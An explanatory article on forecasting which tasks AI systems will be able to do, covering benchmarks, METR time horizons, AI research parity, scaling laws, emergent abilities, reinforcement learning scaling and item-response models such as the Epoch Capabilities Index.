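# Forecasting which tasks AI systems will be able to do, and why capability trends do not settle it

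## What it means to forecast which tasks AI will be able to do

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, and how well. Forecasters use test scores, the amount of computing power developers use for new systems, records of how people use AI, and arguments about what makes a task hard for a machine. Several overall measures of AI ability have risen steadily for years, but forecasters disagree about whether these trends can predict which particular tasks AI will be able to do next.

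### Basic concepts

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

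Many AI systems now work as agents. An agent takes an action, such as running a command, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. Forecasts of what "AI" will do are nearly always about frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain several hundred programming problems and score each model by the share it solves. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, describes a case close to saturation in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues,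 2025) defines as the time humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For one model of early 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because METR's task set had too few tasks that were still hard for the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

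A high score may also fail to carry over to work outside the test. For example, OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts. According to *How close is AI to taking my job*, by the research group Epoch AI, a model matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted.

Extrapolation means fitting a curve to past values of a measure and extending it beyond the data. For example, a measure that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and sixteenfold in two. This arithmetic is easy, but the assumptions behind it are harder to defend. Whatever drove past growth, such as rising compute and better training methods, has to continue at a similar rate. The curve has to have the right shape, which is hard to judge from early data because the start of an S-shaped curve looks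 much like an exponential. The measure also has to keep its meaning at higher levels, which becomes doubtful as scores approach the maximum. A forecast for a task outside the measured set further assumes that the task behaves like those inside it, and an overall score gives no direct evidence for that.

### Three separate questions

A forecast about AI might address how fast it is improving overall, which tasks it will master by a given year, or when it will reach a milestone such as AI research parity. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

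In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra discusses METR's investigation of the AI company Anthropic, which found that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The published measurement used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, so it describes overall pace rather than progress on any particular task. Cotra then asks what would follow if the acceleration compounded, and arrives at superintelligence, AI far beyond human experts, within a year. She calls this the "naive extrapolation". It predicts a milestone from pace without settling which tasks AI would have to master on the way.

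In January 2026 Cotra made ten forecasts about specific tasks in game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. For each field she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she put at about 20%. Forecasts about specific tasks can still be hard to judge. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her August review, she writes that she first decided events had clearly refuted her forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but then found the case more ambiguous.

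A person can also expect a milestone to be far off and still make bold forecasts for particular tasks. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. But he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online game store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

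### The same average with different tasks

The following table gives invented scores for three generations of models on six tasks. Each score is the percentage of attempts that succeed, and 80 or more counts as mastery. Two possible histories, A and B, start from the same first generation.

| Task | Generation 1 (A and B) | A, generation 2 | A, generation 3 | B, generation 2 | B, generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
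| Fix a bug in a program | 50 | 90 | 95 | 60 | 70 |
| Prove a stated theorem | 40 | 85 | 95 | 40 | 50 |
| Review a contract | 40 | 55 | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Win an unfamiliar video game | 20 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Plan a large event | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Choose the next research experiment | 10 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| Average | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Tasks mastered | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The average score rises from 30 to 50 to 70 in both histories, and the number of mastered tasks is the same, but the tasks mastered are different. In history A, models master bug fixing and theorem proving first. In history B, they master contract review and event planning, while bug fixing, which had the highest starting score, still falls short in the third generation. Choosing experiments, which started lowest, jumps from 15 to 85 in a single step.

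An average of 70 over six tasks is compatible with anything from no mastered tasks (all six at 70) to five (five at 80, one at 20). In general, if *n* tasks average *m*, the weakest can score as low as 100 − *n*(100 − *m*), or zero if that number is negative. With six tasks, the average has to reach about 97 to guarantee mastery of every one. With 500 tasks, it has to reach 99.96, and by then the benchmark has long been saturated.

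An average is compatible with many patterns of success on individual tasks, but real abilities may be much more orderly. Suppose that tasks keep the same order of difficulty from one generation of models to the next, and that models differ mainly in a single overall strength. A rising average would then be informative about every task, since the next task models became able to do would be the easiest one still unsolved. The case for extrapolating to single tasks depends on AI systems behaving at least roughly like this, which is an empirical question.

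### AI research parity

The most important milestone in current forecasts is AI research parity, the point at which AI systems working without people would advance AI research about as well as people working without AI. It matters because AI systems that can do AI research could speed up their own improvement. The term comes from *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), which defines parity for any sector as the first point when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people.

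The two wordings are equivalent. Let P(H, A) be the pace of research with both people and AI working, P(0, A) the pace with AI alone, and P(H, 0) the pace with people alone. Removing the people slows research by P(H, A) − P(0, A), and removing the AI slows it by P(H, A) − P(H, 0). Removing the AI therefore slows research more exactly when P(0, A) is greater than P(H, 0), meaning that AI alone would be faster than people alone.

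Cotra places parity between two other milestones. Adequacy comes earlier, when P(0, A) rises above zero and AI can make some progress unaided, however slowly. Supremacy comes later, when P(0, A) exceeds P(H, A) and people only get in the way, as they now would on a team with a chess AI. A technology can be very useful without reaching adequacy. Cotra estimates that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, so farm machinery has not reached even adequacy.

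Two details of the definition need settling before anyone can forecast a date for parity. The first is what "without AI" means for researchers who have used some form of AI for years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) compares the loss of all human staff with a return to the AI of 2020. The second is how parity relates to "full automation". Cotra had earlier used that phrase for the point at which the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace, which she regards as somewhat beyond parity. Redwood Research sets the loss at about 5%. Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The problem is an old one, and Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense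 of AI progress* cites a colleague's count of at least five working definitions of human-level AI.

Other milestones sound similar but measure something else. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters to suppose that AI had achieved "parity with top human researchers" on various research tasks. This milestone compares test results. AI could match humans on every task in a test set while research still depended on humans for work the set left out.

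OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an "automated research intern" as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building one. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Such a system could be very useful at a time when AI working alone would make no progress.

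The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a milestone from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is closer to parity but stricter than it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the SAR as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Parity is a lower bar because it compares AI with the people who actually do the work.

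Each of these milestones depends on which tasks AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Parity does not require AI to beat people at every task, and Cotra expects people to remain better at many of them when it arrives. But in the thought experiment AI must do every task, including those it does worst, and one essential task that it cannot do at all would keep P(0, A) near zero. In the invented table, the third-generation models of histories A and B have the same average score, but one set chooses experiments well 30% of the time and the other 85%, so they would perform very differently as researchers.

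### The strong and weak forms of the claim

The claim that capability trends do not settle which tasks AI will be able to do has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no usable trend exists. Progress depends so heavily on new methods and developers' choices that even forecasts of an overall score are no better than a simple guess, such as "no change" or "the same gain as last year". The weak version is that usable trends exist for averages but not for single tasks. A forecaster may know roughly what the overall score will be next year without knowing which tasks will account for the rise.

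One overall trend that predicted better than simple guesses over several years would refute the strong form. The time horizon is a candidate. Cotra notes that it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. That regularity counts against the strong form, though less than a record of successful predictions would. Cotra extended the trend to the end of 2026 and added a margin for faster growth, but within two months new results made her forecast look much too conservative.

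The weak form requires a more demanding test. Someone would have to take the scores available at some date, pick tasks that models still fail, and predict when models will master each one. Those predictions would have to be more accurate than those of a forecaster who knows only the overall trend. The weak form still allows forecasts about groups of tasks. Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of AI research tasks that AI automates, and a trend in that fraction could be quite reliable without showing which task AI will automate next.

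### Extrapolating abilities or reasoning from difficulty

Even if trends in overall scores cannot show which tasks AI will be able to do, the nature of the tasks might. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) contrasts two forecasting methods. One extrapolates from past abilities and their rate of change. The other starts from what makes a task hard for a machine: how much computing the human brain needs for it, how much training data is available, and how difficult it is to tell good attempts from bad ones.

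His case against relying on projection alone rests largely on past forecasts. Frey and Osborne, in an influential 2013 paper on the computerisation of jobs, expected computers to do well where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which networks learn from examples, overturned that expectation. Economists then came to describe AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which fit the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the generative systems that followed. A 2016 table by Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do had no entry for programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension. In each case the forecasters expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they already had. Their errors about the kinds of task fit the weak form of the claim but leave open whether the overall pace was predictable.

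For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil starts from the brain, which proves that they can be done with a roughly known amount of computation. He estimates this at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or 10<sup>24</sup> over the first thirty years of life, which developers can already match. On most tasks, they can also supply as much data as a person learns from, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one through a search that Erdil estimates took at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations, whereas AI developers have used at most about 10<sup>30</sup>. He spreads the chance of finding such an algorithm evenly over the 15 powers of ten in between. A thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would cover three of them, which gives a 20% chance, and he halves this to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true probability is significantly higher than 10%, partly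 because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

That calculation gives a date for human-level AI but not the order in which AI will reach human level on different tasks. To predict the order, Erdil uses Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, while much abstract reasoning is easier for machines than people expect. On this view, AI should reach human level first on tasks where it has the greatest advantage in data and where the brain's algorithms are least efficient. That would make scientific reasoning vulnerable to automation, although an earlier study counted the need for scientific skill as a reason to expect language models to have difficulty with a task.

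Erdil thinks extrapolating trends is often the more reliable way to forecast the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but he prefers reasoning from difficulty for tasks that it does very poorly or not at all. If he is right, the weak form is too sweeping, because some individual tasks do follow a usable trend once AI can do them with minimal competence.

Reasoning from difficulty is also limited, because it ranks broad kinds of work but seldom gives numbers. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalls having been too pessimistic in November 2023 about progress in mathematics, a field that his later argument would place early in the order of AI progress. Redwood Research did give a number, forecasting that AI's time horizon would be about 4 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's task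 set. The estimate for March 2026 was about 20 times longer, with more than 100 times still plausible.

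## Training experiments: predicting task scores from model size

Researchers can use controlled experiments to partly test Erdil's view that trends are useful for tasks AI can already do to some extent. They train small models by the same method, fit a curve to the results and check whether the curve predicts how a larger model performs. Some of these forecasts have been extremely accurate, but the most accurate ones predict a quantity that is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks.

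### Scaling laws for prediction error

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so lower loss means better prediction. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss to the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable numbers in the network), the number of training tokens *D*, or training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss fell as a power of each of these, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. When only the number of parameters limited performance, doubling it cut the loss by about 5%.

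Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and combined size and data in one formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited data. The team concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and on that basis trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the data and found that the published constants fitted it badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded the results. Their corrected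 values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so ten times the compute would allow about 3.16 times the parameters and 3.16 times the data, which lowers the loss to 1.921. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%. This forecast may well be right, but nobody could work out from it whether the larger model could review a contract. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2020, comparing loss to an economy's smooth growth, which does not reveal the particular technologies behind it.

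Even forecasts of loss can be inaccurate when they extend far beyond the compute used in the fitted runs. In one experiment in *Meta Models* (2026), researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to 81 training runs and tested it on seven larger ones, the largest with 333 times the compute of any run in the fit. The formula missed by 0.149 nats on average, nearly three times the gain from the tenfold increase in the example above (though on different text). A learned statistical model that corrected the formula's errors missed by 0.009 nats. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The strong form of the claim, that no usable trend exists, is therefore false for loss, provided the forecaster uses a good method.

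### Sudden jumps in task scores

Task scores often change abruptly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score for such an ability stays near random guessing up to some model size and then climbs steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

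Extrapolating a flat trend would have misled forecasters about Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame, and proposed trying a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, scored clearly above chance once its training compute reached 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The developers' reasoning about why the task was hard had therefore also led to the wrong answer.

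Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a test gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right, and a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, its expected score is *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Probability *p* of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens per answer | Share of answers entirely right (*p*<sup>10</sup>) |
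|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model improves steadily but its score barely changes. Between 0.8 and 0.95, the score rises by almost 50 points. Small test sets make this jump look even sharper. On a 100-question test, a model with *p* = 0.6 has about a 55% chance of getting every question wrong, so it would often appear to have no ability.

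To test the explanation, the three researchers gave GPT-3 models arithmetic problems and scored the same outputs in two ways. The jumps that appeared when they required the whole answer to be right disappeared when they counted the wrong tokens instead. Using many more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

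If this is the whole explanation, a forecaster who tracks *p* can predict the jump. The forecast would still be less precise than the trend in *p*, because raising *p* to the tenth power magnifies errors. If *p* is forecast to be between 0.88 and 0.92, the score could be between 28% and 43%.

But scoring rules probably do not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still flat, but they noted that this did not let anyone predict where the scores would rise sharply. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability on the correct answer, a continuous measure, and still found sudden jumps. It also points out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since a program that is 95% correct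 may not run.

### How multiple-choice scoring hides the trend

Multiple-choice tests have a separate problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced it through each step of the scoring. Scoring starts with the log of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. The scorer converts this to a probability, divides it by the total probability of the listed options, and gives a point if the correct option has the highest share.

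The last two steps also depend on the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. A forecaster who knows exactly how the probability of the correct answer will grow therefore still cannot tell whether the model will choose it.

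The researchers measured how much each step weakened the correlation between training compute and the result on each question, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On a science test called ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Only 40% did after the division by the total for the listed options, and the share was lower still for the final right-or-wrong score. The probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, since a better model also learns which wrong answers are plausible. But for any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

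Averaging over many questions does not necessarily remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right answer, so these effects need not cancel out. The Brier score, a continuous scoring rule, made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper but did not restore the lost correlation in the 2024 paper, so a smooth curve can still be hard to predict from compute.

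### Does one gain predict the next?

A forecaster outside an AI company usually sees only published scores. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a forum post, tested whether the tasks that improved most in one generation of models also improve most in the next. It used Google's published results for PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and compared each task's gain from the small model to the medium one with its gain from the medium model to the large one. The first gain explained about 4% of the variation in the second (*R*² = 0.04). Similar comparisons using the models Gopher and Chinchilla gave correlations near zero.

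Noise in the scores is the obvious suspect, but its effect is more complicated than it looks. An accidentally high score for the medium model raises the first gain and lowers the second, so pure noise would give a correlation of −0.5. Real differences between tasks push the other way. If tasks have steady gains that differ with variance τ², and each score has a random error with variance σ², the correlation is

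(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

which is zero only when the two variances are equal. PaLM's *R*² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, which would require τ² to be about 1.75 times σ². That is perfectly possible for one family of models. The author thought it unlikely that signal and noise would balance so closely every time, though a commenter replied that the results might contain just enough signal to offset the noise. Other commenters pointed out that the smaller Gopher models scored near chance on many tasks, so those comparisons contribute little.

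Ceiling effects could also hide a pattern, because a task at 95% has almost no room to improve. To check this, the author converted Gopher's scores to log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, and still found no correlation. Few of the scores were above 90% anyway. But one commenter reported a positive correlation for PaLM that was clearer in log-odds, so the scale may explain part of the PaLM result.

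A third explanation is that scores on each task follow an S-shaped curve that starts to rise at a different model size. The first gain would then help predict the next only if the medium model happened to be partway up the curve. PaLM's parameter count grew about eightfold at each step, and Gopher's grew about fortyfold between the two larger models, so many tasks could go from the bottom of the curve to the top in a single step. If so, models closer together in size would reveal a pattern that the published ones miss. The 2022 analysis is therefore good evidence against forecasting a task from its last gain alone, but weak evidence that better data would not help.

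### Predictions that worked

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before training finished, the company registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval, based on models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = α*C*<sup>−*k*</sup>

where *C* is training compute and the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. On a logarithmic scale, an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so progress shows up long before a model is useful.

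OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the result for the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. However, the method excludes the 15 hardest problems, because their pass rates are too low to measure, and it predicts only averages over groups of problems. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale. The report also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

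In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used results from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They found that a small number of underlying abilities could account for performance on many benchmarks, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. Performance on several apparently emergent tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves that they could predict from the results of small models. Scores on simpler benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. These findings are evidence for the orderly case, in which tasks keep roughly the same order of difficulty. Statistical models that put all abilities on one scale rely on a similar assumption. However, research cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model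 Capabilities* (2026) indicates that performance can look more predictable than it otherwise would when developers train models on test tasks.

Neither approach helps much when every available model is at chance and nothing else is known about the task. Snell and colleagues tackled this case with fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, that is, at an earlier stage of general ability, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. More examples move the threshold further. The team described the threshold *T* for *n* examples as

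*T*(*n*) = *k*(log *n*)<sup>*a*</sup> + *c*

and then reduced *n* to the handful in an ordinary prompt, which gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. In some cases the method worked with models trained on a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. It therefore forecast a single ability before it appeared, which the weak form of the claim suggests is impossible. But a fourfold increase in compute is small. PaLM's jump on Word in Context, for example, happened somewhere within an eightfold increase. An error of 0.1 nats also matters more for larger models, because their loss falls slowly as compute grows. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level would lower the loss by only about 0.09 nats. Forecasting when a model of that size would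 reach a threshold would require much greater precision.

### How often the fits fail

Successful examples do not show how often prediction works on an ordinary set of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, moved too erratically to fit a curve, or showed no trend. The earlier study had reported that averages over dozens of tasks were easier to predict than single tasks, which matches the weak form.

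The result also depends on the experimental set-up. For ten tasks, Lourie and colleagues could compare two research projects that had trained models on some of the same collections of text. Scores on a test called CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one project but changed direction in the other, which used different prompts and a different number of answer choices. Even changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data seemed better for a task. A forecaster who finds a good fit in one laboratory's results therefore cannot assume it will hold in another's.

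The 39% comes from one set of models, so it is not a general rate, and some of the failures may be due to the measurements. In one project, a reading test called BoolQ seemed to have no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A task whose scores jump also counts as a failure because they don't follow a simple curve, though a forecaster with enough data might still fit an S-shaped curve to them. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

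Some newer work supports that hope. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens, without assuming any particular curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves fitted in the usual way, and it also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data. This is the strongest evidence here against the weak form, since the predictions are for single tasks. However, the error on some tasks can be much larger than the average, and the method relies on earlier scores, which provide little information when they are all at chance.

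Other recent successes concern average scores. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), researchers fitted separate curves for 17 tasks and combined them to predict the overall score of a larger model left out of the fit. They predicted 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865. Errors on individual tasks can cancel in the combined score, so this result is better evidence for the accuracy of the combined forecast than of the 17 separate ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of different sizes, trained with different strategies, all fall on one curve linking loss to average accuracy on five tasks.

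These regularities seem to depend on the training data staying the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, loss corresponds closely to ability among models trained on the same data, even when they differ in size, design and training settings. Someone forecasting what AI will be able to do in two years cannot assume the data will stay the same.

### Reinforcement learning

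Scaling laws for loss describe only the first stage of training. Many of the most important abilities now come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Its share of compute has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) notes an increase of more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

In this stage, researchers can measure success on the training tasks directly, and the usual curve is S-shaped:

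*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R* is the success rate after compute *C*, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model is halfway to the ceiling, and *B* controls how steep the rise is. The 2025 paper found that curves fitted to the early part of a training run closely matched the final result. It also found that a method that does better at small scale can do worse at large scale, so a short experiment is a risky guide to which method will do best at large scale.

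The ceiling is hard to estimate early in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that scores usually begin to flatten only late in training, beyond the compute most researchers can afford, so some groups use a straight line in the logarithm of compute instead. Both curves fitted the observed data almost perfectly, with an average *R*² above 0.99. Beyond the data, predictions were very reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and for the average score, but they varied more for coding and planning, so an excellent fit to past results does not guarantee an equally good forecast for every kind of task. Doubling the compute is also a small increase compared with the tenfold increase from o1 to o3.

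*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that no such laws exist for arbitrary training environments. One difficulty is that the training data in reinforcement learning keep changing because they depend on the model's behaviour, whereas the text a model learns to predict does not. The paper also criticises earlier studies for fitting curves without checking their predictions on larger runs. Regular progress in one environment is therefore weak grounds for expecting the same curve in another, even with the same model and training method.

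## Statistical models that put all abilities on one scale

Training experiments usually compare models built by the same method, but following progress over several years requires comparing models from different developers. Many of those models were never tested on the same benchmarks, because benchmarks saturate and researchers move on to harder ones. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with a similar problem, that of comparing pupils who sit different exams. It estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the test items together.

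*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applies a closely related method to AI. It treats each benchmark as a single item and uses average scores, since results on individual questions are often unavailable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach. It ranks the models and also orders the benchmarks by difficulty, so in the best case a forecaster could look up which benchmarks the next models will master.

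### How the model works

The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

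For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 4. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77, which is 0.43 below the difficulty, so its expected score is σ(4 × −0.43), or 15%, where σ is the logistic function. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has an estimated capability of 2.65, so its expected score is σ(4 × 0.45), or 86%. With a slope of 1, the two scores would be 39% and 61%. Slopes tend to be steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, and shallow when it mixes easy and hard ones.

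The fitting program has to work out both the capabilities and the difficulties from the scores, which is possible only if the benchmarks have some models in common. Suppose every slope is 1 and benchmark E has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on E, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on E, so its capability is 2. B also scores 27% on a harder benchmark, H, which means its capability is one unit below H's difficulty, so H's difficulty must be 3. Model C takes only H and scores 73%, which means its capability is one unit above H's difficulty, or 4. A and C have no test in common, but because B took both benchmarks, we can tell that C is 4 units ahead of A.

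This comparison depends entirely on B. If B had scored 12% on H instead of 27%, H's difficulty would be 4 and C's capability would be 5. In real data the slopes are unknown too, so each benchmark needs scores from at least two models of different capability, and preferably many more, to link it to the others. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

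The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the expected scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current ECI, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so any regular rise over time comes from the benchmark scores.

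### The trend and its extrapolation

From 2023 onwards, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate does not depend much on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, the median rate was 0.54. The starting date matters more. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42.

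Continuing the main trend for three years adds 1.65 units, so the paper forecasts a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of such a number is unclear, so they also fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon. It gives 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Because the formula is exponential, the slower trend's somewhat lower capability of about 3.8 would make the time horizon roughly ten times shorter.

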